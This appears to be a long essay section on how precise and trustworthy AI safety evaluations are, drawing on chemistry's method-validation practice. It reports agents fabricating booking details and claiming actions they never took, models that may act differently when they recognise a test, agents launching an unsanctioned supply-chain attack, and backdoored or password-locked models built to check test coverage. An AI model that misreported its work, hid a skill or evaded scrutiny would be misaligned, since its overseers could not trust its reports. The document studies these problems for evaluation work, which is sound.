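Unlike a tablet measured by a chemist, a model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated office, customer service and personal tasks. In a flight-booking task, one agent got a card error, concluded that the website was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it invented reservation details and started adding the flights to a calendar. Agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and only in this task, but an agent could also recognise a test without saying so.

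If a model could recognise a test, it would also be hard to check whether a dangerous fault had been fixed. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack on targets through software they rely on. If a newer model attacked less often in the same scenario, it might be safer, or it might behave better because it suspected a test. Repeating the test wouldn't show which explanation was right.

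Suppose a model gives harmful help with 8% of harmful requests in ordinary use. In an evaluation, it recognises three-quarters of the harmful requests as tests and refuses them all, but treats the rest normally. Its measured rate will be about 2% in every run. The evaluator could certify this figure as repeatable, but the figure would describe only how the model behaves under test.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

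Model judges can also be repeatable and wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times with the same instructions, and nine people independently scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
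| Average standard deviation of the three scores | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with the people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score minus the people's average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama was both the more repeatable judge and the more biased, so a limit on scatter would have favoured the worse judge. Disagreement among the people doesn't explain the gap, since the average correlation between pairs of them was 0.967. The judges' accuracy also depended on the subject. Llama's correlation with people was 0.592 on factual questions but 0.026 on mathematics.

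These judges are weak by current standards, and they rated the general quality of a very small model's answers, not whether the answers were harmful. The international exercise that UK AISI describes is closer to a safety evaluation. Two judge models assessed whether agents had leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, in nine languages. They disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the annotators in most languages.

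A judge can also give the same verdict on every run but for different reasons. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had judges check whether AI-written career documents followed their instructions. Verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time across repeated runs, but for instructions that involved counting words, the stated reasons were as little as 19% consistent. A judge that counts 155 words in one run and 162 in the next will correctly pass the text under a 200-word limit both times, but may misjudge a 198-word text. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code, which can also supply the correct count as a reference value.

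### Responses that people have labelled

Most questions about harm have no equivalent of a word count, so the usual check on a judge is a set of responses that people have labelled. Suppose the judge flags a share $d$ of the truly harmful responses and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If the model's true rate of harmful help is $p$, the measured rate is $m = dp + f(1-p)$, which gives

$$p = \frac{m-f}{d-f}$$

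Suppose people label 100 responses harmful and 400 harmless, and the judge flags 80 of the harmful ones and 8 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate $d$ is then 0.80 and its false-positive rate $f$ is 0.02. A measured rate of 3.6% for a new model would then mean a true rate of about 2.1%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $d$ and $f$. Eight false alarms among 400 harmless responses are consistent with a false alarm rate from about 1% to 4%. At 1%, the model's true failure rate would be 3.3%, and at 4%, false alarms alone could account for everything the judge flagged. With 4,000 harmless responses and the same false alarm rate, the range for the true failure rate would narrow to between 1.4% and 2.5%, ignoring the uncertainty in $d$. For a model that rarely fails, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into harmless responses.

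With labelled responses, evaluators can certify how a judge compares with particular people on particular material, but not that the judge will make the same errors on a new model's answers or that the test prompts resemble what attackers will send.

The labels may also be wrong. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, argue that the true value is often unknowable in such tasks, that experts make mistakes, and that averaging many people's ratings doesn't produce a true value either. They examined the WS353 dataset, in which 13 to 16 people rated the similarity of each of 353 word pairs from 0 to 10. Only one pair, "tiger" and "tiger", had an obvious correct answer.

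When Welty and colleagues repeated the ratings years later, the average for "Arafat" and "peace" had fallen from 6.73 to 1.19. Many of the pairs that changed most involved names whose fame or associations had changed. Harm labels can also become outdated, since instructions for attacking a piece of software become much less dangerous once everyone has installed the fix. A reference set for judges would therefore need a date and occasional relabelling. It could also include items with obvious answers, like the pair "tiger" and "tiger" in the word ratings. A bare refusal and a complete phishing email would be two such items. They would expose a clearly faulty judge, but a judge that labels them correctly may still be poor at borderline cases.

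### Planting known failures

In a spiking study, the chemist knows the right answer because they added a known amount of the substance. An evaluator could similarly write a program that sends each test prompt to a model that reliably refuses, replaces about 5% of the refusals with saved harmful responses, and logs each replacement. If the program planted 103 harmful responses among 2,000 and the test found 85 of them, the recovery would be 83%. Chemists report the same statistic, the percentage of the added amount that the method finds.

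Planted responses test every step after the model answers, including how the software extracts the response, how the judge labels it and how the evaluator counts the labels. They don't test the prompts. For that, the evaluator would need a model with a deliberate weakness, such as an open model trained to give harmful help only when the user claims to be a nurse. A jailbreak test that never triggers the weakness has a gap in its coverage. For a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator could use a model trained to hide a known skill unless the prompt contains a password, and see how much of the skill the test uncovers without the password.

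Training a model to fail at a chosen rate seldom produces exactly that rate, so someone would have to measure how often the model fails. Using a judge with unknown errors would make that measurement circular. The evaluator could avoid this by training the model to produce something code can recognise, such as a harmless marker phrase, instead of real instructions.

Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones. In chemistry, a drug just mixed into a sample can be easier to extract than a residue bound to an animal's tissue. A weakness from deliberate training might likewise be cruder than one that arises by accident. A recovery of 95% would be good evidence that the test can find planted failures, but it would probably overestimate the share of natural failures the test finds.

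### A second method

When a laboratory compares two methods, ICH prefers the second to use a different measurement principle, so that the two are unlikely to share the same error. It also wants the laboratory to report the second method's accuracy, so a comparison with an untested method provides little evidence.

An evaluator can compare what an agent reported with what it did. One agent that Baek and colleagues tested wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but its instruction to the email program included no attachment. Another said that a flight payment had gone through and then added the flights to a calendar, although the browser had never shown a confirmation. A judge that saw only the final messages could have marked both tasks as complete every time. Baek and colleagues had their judge read the full record of actions and worded the criteria as factually as possible.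 For example, "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to verify than a ban on disclosing sensitive information. (An API key is a password that one program uses to access another.) Code could check that criterion by searching the emails for the key.

Two language models are a weaker pair of methods because they can share errors. Tiwari's two judges correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with people, and both scored too generously. An evaluator without human ratings might have been reassured by their agreement. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, as Larsen's two judges showed. For malicious code, an evaluator could run the program on an isolated computer as a second method, but it is harder to think of an equivalent for a persuasive phishing email.

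### Agreement between institutes

Agreement between laboratories directly tests reproducibility, and government AI safety institutes have started collecting the data for it. In late 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same three tests on the open model Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured an accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. After sharing code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and the length of output it allowed. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%.

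The correction reduced the RSD between institutes from 3.6% to 0.9%. The institutes had seen one another's results before arriving at 0.9%, so that figure shows what they can achieve when they cooperate but isn't a fair estimate of how closely independent teams would agree. Chemists suspect the same problem when the participants in a collaborative trial agree unusually well. The 3.6% figure is a better guide to how closely three organisations would agree if they followed the same short description of a test.

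On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7 out of 100. There was no fault to correct this time; the US team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. The teams were measuring somewhat different things, so the average of their scores wouldn't be a meaningful reference value. A test protocol has to specify whether it measures a model's ordinary performance or the best a skilled user can get from it. The second is usually more relevant for dangerous capabilities.

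The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) followed this with an exercise that compared AI and human evaluators across languages. The most informative comparison came in 2026, when Baek and colleagues at the Singapore and Korean institutes ran twelve scenarios on three unnamed models. The institutes shared the scenarios, scoring criteria and judge, but each built its own software. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per model. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the task correctly and met every safety criterion.

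| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five points of each other, a difference that chance could easily explain with about 60 runs per figure. The figures in the remaining pair differ by 23 points, or about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, which would be unusual even for the largest of six differences. Nearly all of this gap came from whether the agent did the task correctly, since Model B met every safety criterion in 100% of runs with Singapore's software and 98.3% with Korea's. An evaluator interested only in data leaks would therefore have found excellent agreement in this pair, even though its combined scores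 differed the most.

Close agreement can also hide differences. On Korea's scenarios, Model C's combined scores were almost equal, but it completed the task correctly in 65.4% of runs with Singapore's software and 50.0% with Korea's. The institutes also set different limits on run length. Singapore's software cut off 17 of its 180 runs, which the researchers left out of the percentages. None of Korea's runs reached the limit. If Model C's eight unfinished runs counted as failures, its 19.2% with Singapore's software would become 16.7%.

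Even perfect agreement would not have ruled out bias, because both institutes used the same model as the judge and as the simulated user. If that judge overlooked a certain kind of leak, both institutes would have missed it. Institutes that want their consensus to serve as a reference value should use different judges, and ideally different prompts, although they would then probably agree less closely.

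### AILuminate's reference models

MLCommons, a non-profit association of technology companies and researchers, already uses reference models in its safety benchmark, AILuminate. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, calculates the percentage of unsafe responses, and divides it by the score of a reference system. To set the reference score, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores.

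A chatbot's grade depends on the ratio. It is Very Good at 0.5 or below, Good between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair from 1.5 up to 3, and Poor at 3 or above. Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute limit of 0.1% unsafe responses.

Ghosh and colleagues consider judge errors the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. They designed the judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it flags many safe responses as unsafe. They argue that comparison with the reference models substantially reduces the effect of this bias on grades, because the reference models' scores contain the same bias.

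This works well for unsafe responses that the judge misses. If it misses a fifth of them for every model, all the scores fall by a fifth and the ratios don't change. False alarms don't cancel in this way, because they add almost the same amount to every score. The next table assumes a reference system with a true rate of 2% and a judge that catches every unsafe response but also flags 3% of the safe ones. (The figures are invented.)

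| True rate | True ratio and grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5, Very Good | 3.97% | 0.80, Good |
| 2% | 1.0, Good | 4.94% | 1.0, Good |
| 4% | 2.0, Fair | 6.88% | 1.39, Good |
| 8% | 4.0, Poor | 10.76% | 2.18, Fair |

False alarms move every ratio closer to 1, so the safer chatbot loses a grade and the two less safe ones each gain one. An evaluator who knew the false alarm rate could remove this distortion by correcting both scores with the formula for labelled responses before dividing them. Dividing by a reference also adds the reference's uncertainty to the result. If the two scores have independent errors and an RSD of 10% each, their ratio has an RSD of about 14%.

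AILuminate's reference also differs from a chemist's in that MLCommons doesn't intend it to stay fixed. Ghosh and colleagues expect it to improve over time and so raise the standard. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a grade of Good means a level of safety competitive with the state of the art. A chatbot with 3% unsafe responses would be Good against a reference at 2.5%, but only Fair once better open models had lowered the reference to 1.5%. A moving reference is reasonable for a buyer comparing products, but a change in a grade then can't show whether the test itself has drifted.

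MLCommons can store the weights of its reference models indefinitely, so it could check for drift by running each retired pair alongside the new pair. If the old pair's score rose from 2.5% to 3.5% after an update to the judge, with the prompts and software unchanged, the judge would be the likely cause.

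## How a threshold could be set for each kind of evaluation

Chemists have to explain where the precision limits in their validation protocols come from. *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies* (Barwick, 2025), a template published by Eurachem, lists the usual sources. A regulation or published method may already state a limit. Otherwise, the laboratory can use the limit from a similar procedure known to be fit for purpose, match the precision of the method it is replacing, or adopt the best precision that current methods achieve. It can also derive a limit from a product specification, such as a rule that tablets must contain 95% to 105% of the declared dose.

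AI evaluators have fewer ways to set a limit than analytical chemists do. A limit based on past performance, like Belz's guides of 12% and 1%, is useful only if the earlier evaluations are known to have been good enough for the decisions that depended on them. A conventional limit, like the 10% that Choi and colleagues applied to judges, is easy to agree on, but nobody can say what would go wrong just above it. The remaining option is to base the limit on a specification, which for a safety evaluation means the decision that the result has to support.

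### Working back from a release rule

Suppose a developer may release a model only if its violation rate, the share of harmful requests it helps with, is below 5% with a one-sided 95% margin. Let $m$ be the measured rate and $s$ its standard error, which is the standard deviation that the rate would have if the developer repeated the whole test many times. If the errors are roughly normal, the rule is

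$$m + 1.645\,s \le 5\%, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \le \frac{5\% - m}{1.645}$$

The largest allowed standard error is 1.2 percentage points (an RSD of 41%) at a measured 3%, but only 0.12 points (an RSD of 2.5%) at 4.8%. The next table adds the number of independent prompts needed for each standard error and the number needed under a flat 15% RSD limit.

| Measured rate | Largest standard error, in points | Same, as an RSD | Prompts the decision needs | Prompts a 15% limit needs |
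|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.82 | 91% | 59 | 2,178 |
| 3% | 1.22 | 41% | 197 | 1,438 |
| 4% | 0.61 | 15% | 1,040 | 1,067 |
| 4.8% | 0.12 | 2.5% | 30,914 | 882 |

The flat limit happens to be about right when the measured rate is 4%. At 3%, it requires the developer to collect seven times as many prompts as the decision needs. At 4.8%, it allows a standard error of 0.72 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 6%.

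The normal formula underestimates the upper bound when failures are few. Six failures in 197 prompts is a rate of 3.0%, but an exact calculation puts the upper bound at about 5.9%, so the model should not pass. A model with eleven failures in 367 prompts, also 3.0%, would pass.

A developer also has to choose the number of prompts before seeing the rate. If it kept adding prompts until the bound fell below 5%, the model would have many chances to pass by luck, and the risk of releasing a bad model would rise above 5%. If the number of prompts is just large enough for a measured rate of 3% to pass, a model whose true rate is 3% would fail about half the time, because about half of its measured rates would be above 3%. Around 830 prompts would raise its chance of passing to about 90%.

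### Guard bands

A guard band is the distance between a legal limit and the stricter limit that engineers apply to measurements. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), also known as JCGM 106, explains how to choose its width. Without a guard band, an item passes whenever its measured value is within the limit. A model measured at 4.9% would then pass a 5% limit, even though the chance that its true rate exceeds 5% could be close to half. If the errors are normally distributed, a guard band of two standard errors limits the chance of wrongly passing a model to 2.3%. The release rule above uses 1.645 standard errors, which limits it to 5%.

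The guard band can lie above or below the limit, depending on which mistake matters more. OIML gives the example of nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth but that some animals produce naturally. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory wants to be 95% sure that an animal exceeds it before treating the sample as suspect. The laboratory measures ten samples spiked close to the limit and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. Because it has only ten results, it multiplies this by 1.83, from the t-distribution, instead of 1.645. The guard band is therefore 0.37, and the laboratory treats samples at 2.37 or above as suspect.

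The release rule puts a guard band below the 5% limit. A government that wanted to fine a developer for exceeding the limit would need a guard band above it. With a standard error of 0.5 points, a developer could release a model measured at 4.2% or less, and a government could fine the developer if the model measured 5.8% or more. A result between those figures would not be strong enough evidence for either a release or a fine.

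A guard band makes an imprecise evaluation harder to pass but doesn't limit the imprecision, so some rules also cap the uncertainty itself. OIML describes one such rule for checking measuring instruments, in which twice the standard uncertainty may be at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed. If a scale may be off by 3 g, twice the standard uncertainty of the check can be at most 1 g. If a violation rate may be anywhere from 0% to 5%, which is 2.5 points either side of the midpoint, the same ratio caps the standard error at 0.42 points. The developer would need about 2,700 independent prompts to meet that cap, and would know before starting that any result up to 4.3% passes. This cap is probably the closest equivalent of a chemist's acceptance criterion, although it is in percentage points and is derived from the release threshold.

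Neither device protects against bias. OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic error it knows about. If a judge catches only 80% of harmful responses and never flags harmless ones, a true rate of 5% gives a measured rate of 4%. The developer should then compare its results with 4% instead of 5%, which lowers the largest allowable standard error at a measured 3% from 1.2 percentage points to 0.6.

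### A protocol for each kind of test

The three kinds of safety evaluation need different rules about what to hold fixed and what to vary. The values in this table are examples, and a developer with other thresholds would calculate its own numbers.

| | Refusal test | Jailbreak test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fixed | Model version, temperature, product instructions, safeguards, judge | The same, plus the attacker, its feedback and the number of attempts | Tools, time and token budgets, grader; refusal training and safeguards removed as far as possible |
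| Vary | Seed, day, server | Seeds of the model and the attacker | Seed, and the method of drawing out the skill |
| Runs | 5 responses to each of 1,000 prompts | 2 campaigns of 50 attempts on each of 61 scenarios | 5 attempts at each of 68 tasks |
| Statistic | Violation rate; share of prompts with mixed labels | Share of scenarios broken within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Mean pass rate; share of tasks passed at least once |
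| Limit | Upper bound below 5% for each statistic | Upper bound below 10% at 100 attempts | Upper bound below the score that triggers safeguards |
| After a failure | Find the cause, fix it, test on new prompts | Fix the weakness, test on new scenarios | Apply the safeguards, or add tasks |

### Refusal tests

Evaluations that measure a violation rate also need a limit on disagreement between runs, because the average rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated on a few prompts or spread across many. With a 3% violation rate and five runs per prompt, a model that always fails on the same prompts produces no mixed labels, while one that has a 3% chance of failing on each prompt produces them on about 14% of prompts.

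A developer can also base the disagreement limit on the share of prompts it could tolerate yielding harmful help at least once in five runs. Each of those prompts either yields harmful help every time or has mixed labels. The share that yields it every time can't exceed the violation rate, so if the violation rate and the share of mixed prompts are each below 5%, less than 10% of prompts yield harmful help within five runs. A developer that could tolerate only 7% would need tighter limits. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, but with three runs, only about 9% of the second model's prompts would have mixed labels instead of 14%.

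This limit requires a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100, about 5% of the prompts that the model always refuses will have mixed labels, which is enough to reach the limit. At one false alarm in 1,000, the figure is 0.5%. People could check every mixed prompt by hand, since a model near the limit would have only about 50 of them. If the judge caused the mixed labels, the evaluator can correct it and relabel all the saved responses without running the model again. If the model caused them, the developer has to change the model and test it on new prompts, since a second run on the old ones could pass by chance.

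Whether a model passes can depend on the configuration tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests through the programming interface without product instructions, and to 99.53% (± 0.08%) on the claude.ai website. The violation rates are therefore 5.33% and 0.47%. If the ± figures are 95% margins, the RSDs are 7% and 9%, so both results would meet a 15% limit. But under the 5% rule for violation rates, the developer could release the model on the website and not through the interface. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and it graded strictly, counting as violations some responses that discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. A rule would have to specify the configuration, the safeguards and the grading standard.

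### Jailbreak tests

The number of attempts can change which model looks safer, and by how much. In a test for Anthropic, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, hiding malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. Without extra defences, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, more than a threefold difference. But at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and in 27 for Opus 5, a much smaller gap. The protocol therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance.

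The same test shows how a low RSD can mislead. With 8,000 independent attempts, a success rate of 9.26% has an RSD of about 3.5%. But 40 scenarios are a small sample of the situations a coding agent might meet. If they were a random sample, 31 broken scenarios would give a 95% interval of about 62% to 88% for the share that can be broken.

The limit should therefore apply to scenarios. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts would break fewer than 10% of scenarios. The developer could pass with 29 scenarios if the attacker broke none, 46 if it broke one, or 61 if it broke two. If the developer splits the 100 attempts into two campaigns with fresh seeds, and the attacker breaks several scenarios in one campaign but not in the other, an attacker with more attempts would probably break more scenarios.

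After a failure, the developer needs to test the repaired model on new scenarios, because it might pass the old ones just by blocking the particular attacks that worked. Running a frozen control model at the same time would show whether the attacker or the judge had changed since the first test.

### Dangerous-capability tests

Good tasks are scarce in these tests, and repeated runs can meet an RSD limit without making up for the shortage. Suppose a test has 20 tasks and the model has a 40% chance of passing each one. It would pass 8 tasks per run on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 2.19, so the RSD is 27%. Averaging five runs lowers the RSD to 12%, which meets a 15% limit, but the test still has only 20 tasks. Another model might pass the same 8 tasks every time and always fail the other 12. Its RSD would be zero, but its 40% pass rate would still have a standard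 error of √(0.4 × 0.6/20), or 11 percentage points, as an estimate of its performance on new tasks of the same kind, however often the evaluator repeated the test.

Whether a standard error of 11 points is too large depends on the threshold. If stronger safeguards are required once a model can pass 60% of such tasks, the standard error can be up to 12 points when the measured pass rate is 40%, and 20 tasks are just enough. When the measured rate is 50%, the limit is 6 points. Meeting that limit takes 68 tasks if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the number needed.

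The choice of statistic can matter more than its precision. Over five attempts, a model that passes every task 40% of the time would pass 92% of the tasks at least once, while a model that always passes 40% of the tasks and always fails the rest would still pass 40%. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests included results for passing within five attempts. That statistic suits threats where the attacker can tell which attempt worked, such as a program that either breaks into a computer or doesn't. The mean pass rate is more relevant for a laboratory procedure that takes months to try.

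Anthropic's biology results include scores far above the threshold and one just above it. On a virology exam with images, the threshold for a notable score is 0.221, the experts' average. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on a new version of the testing software, but they scored 0.56 and 0.59 on the old version. This reversal would matter for a ranking, but not for the threshold, which both models exceed by more than 0.3 on either version. On two longer virology tasks, the threshold is 0.80, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.87 on one and 0.81 on the other, only 0.01 above the threshold.

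Missing a dangerous capability is usually worse than applying safeguards too early, so the developer should have to show that the upper bound is below the threshold. Under this rule, if the standard error were 0.03, any score above 0.75 on the longer virology tasks would count as notable. An imprecise result would lead to safeguards by default, and a developer that disagreed could pay for more tasks.

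Not every capability test needs a precision limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess capability levels from "additional informational assessments", and a limit could reasonably apply only to the first group.

### What developers and governments disclose

Developers already repeat many tests, but the number of runs and the way they report results vary, even within one document. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it standardised one cybersecurity jailbreak test on eight runs per model "for tighter error bars and reproducibility". It also used eight attempts per model for designing RNA sequences, and eight per scenario and difficulty level for simulated influence campaigns, where it reported the median at the highest difficulty. For malicious requests to its coding agent, it ran each of 61 prompts ten times and reported a refusal rate of 90.3%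 without a margin of error. The 95% margin for new prompts would be 2.4 points if all 610 responses were independent, and 7.4 points if the model always treated a given prompt the same way. A reader would need the results for each prompt to choose between these margins.

Where Anthropic does give margins, it mostly uses them to interpret differences. Its card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a slight decline on election integrity as "within the margin of error". That is a fair reading, but a limit would also require the margin to be small enough to detect a decline that matters. In the Fable 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, multi-turn election tests gave appropriate response rates of 90% (± 5%) for Mythos 5.1 and 93% (± 5%) for Mythos 5, which can't rule out a decline of several points.

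OpenAI reports confidence intervals for some tests, and the Singapore and Korean institutes repeated their tests ten times. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan and developers on a benchmark of hidden instructions, for which Gray Swan reports success rates within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. For Fable 5.1, these were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%. The figures are based on five successes in 7,124 attempts, so even if the attempts were independent, the rate for one attempt could be from about 0.02% to 0.16%. That is precise enough to separate Fable 5.1 from Opus 5, at 0.4%, but a 15% RSD limit would have required roughly 63,000 attempts.

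Error bars don't reveal mistakes in the setup. Gray Swan found that some results labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards came from runs in which the model had been thinking, because the default setting had changed and the testers hadn't specified one. Every repeat would have contained the same mistake. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an even larger effect of configuration. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio told OpenAI, an updated variant refused every one. Repeated runs of either variant would have agreed closely, so a report that gave only an RSD would have left out the main finding.

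A developer can derive a precision limit from a threshold only if the threshold is a number. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on Anthropic's next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model has not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complains that nobody can tell what score would have reached it. Anthropic weighs expert opinion, human trials and automated scores together, which is sensible when no single test is a good proxy for the danger, but this means nobody can calculate how precise each one has to be.

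### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, comes closest to an official rule. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

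Developers that sign the chapter promise evaluations with "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility". The chapter defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, so that others can check them. A chemist would call part of this repeatability. Developers may demonstrate reproducibility by having an independent third party successfully repeat the evaluation, or by giving the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. The examples of internal validity include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and rerunning evaluations several times under different conditions, which covers intermediate precision and robustness. But neither the glossary nor the appendix on model evaluations gives a number of runs or a maximum acceptable error.

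The code contains something like a guard band. A developer may skip parts of the process for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier, safe one. The new model qualifies only if its scores on simple capability benchmarks are no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error", and the developer allows for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The code doesn't specify how wide. Suppose each model answers a separate sample of 1,000 questions and gets about half right. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a 95% guard band is 3.7 points wide. If the new model had to score 3.7 points below the old one, an exact copy of the old model would fail 95% of the time. However, the code allows developers to disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk. If a developer decided in advance that a 5-point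 increase met that description, subtracting the guard band would let a new model pass with a score up to 1.3 points higher than the old one's.

### What repetition costs

Computing is a small part of the cost of a refusal test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each prompt has 200 tokens and each response 1,000, five responses to each of 1,000 prompts cost about $210. A judge at the same price, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 100 for each response, adds $80. Even the 31,000 prompts for a model measured at 4.8% would cost only about $1,800 to run and judge, with one response per prompt. Writing that many prompts that really differ from one another would be much harder.

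Agent tests cost more. Anthropic allowed up to a million tokens for each attempt at the RNA task. At the new prices, a million tokens costs between $8 and $40, depending on the mix of input and output, so five attempts at each of 68 such tasks would cost from $2,700 to $13,600. In another test, which involved predicting whether virus shells assemble correctly, each model made eight attempts under each of five conditions, with up to 24 hours and a dedicated processor for each attempt. That is up to 960 processor-hours per model. These costs are small for a leading developer, but not for a university or a small evaluator.

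Human testing is the hardest to repeat. One outside team spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, and a second attempt by the same people would not be independent, because they would remember what had worked. Experts also disagree: two chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. More runs of the model would not resolve this disagreement, so the money would be better spent on more chemists.

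Time before a release is also short. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, after 15 working days. The European code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Each new version makes some earlier runs outdated, so requiring many repeats could discourage a developer from fixing a problem late. A sensible rule would require the full number of runs only for the version the company intends to release.

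Repetition is most valuable near a threshold, so a developer could save effort by testing in two stages. Drug makers do this when they measure 10 tablets, then 20 more if the first result is unclear. Under the 5% release rule, the first stage might use 500 prompts, and the model would pass with 15 failures or fewer. Otherwise the developer would send 3,000 new prompts, and the model would pass with at most 126 failures, or 4.2%. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has less than a 2.5% chance of passing each stage, so its chance of passing at either stage is below 5%. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass at the first stage about 95% of the time. A first-stage result of 15 failures would have an RSD of 25%, so it would fail a flat 15% RSD limit.
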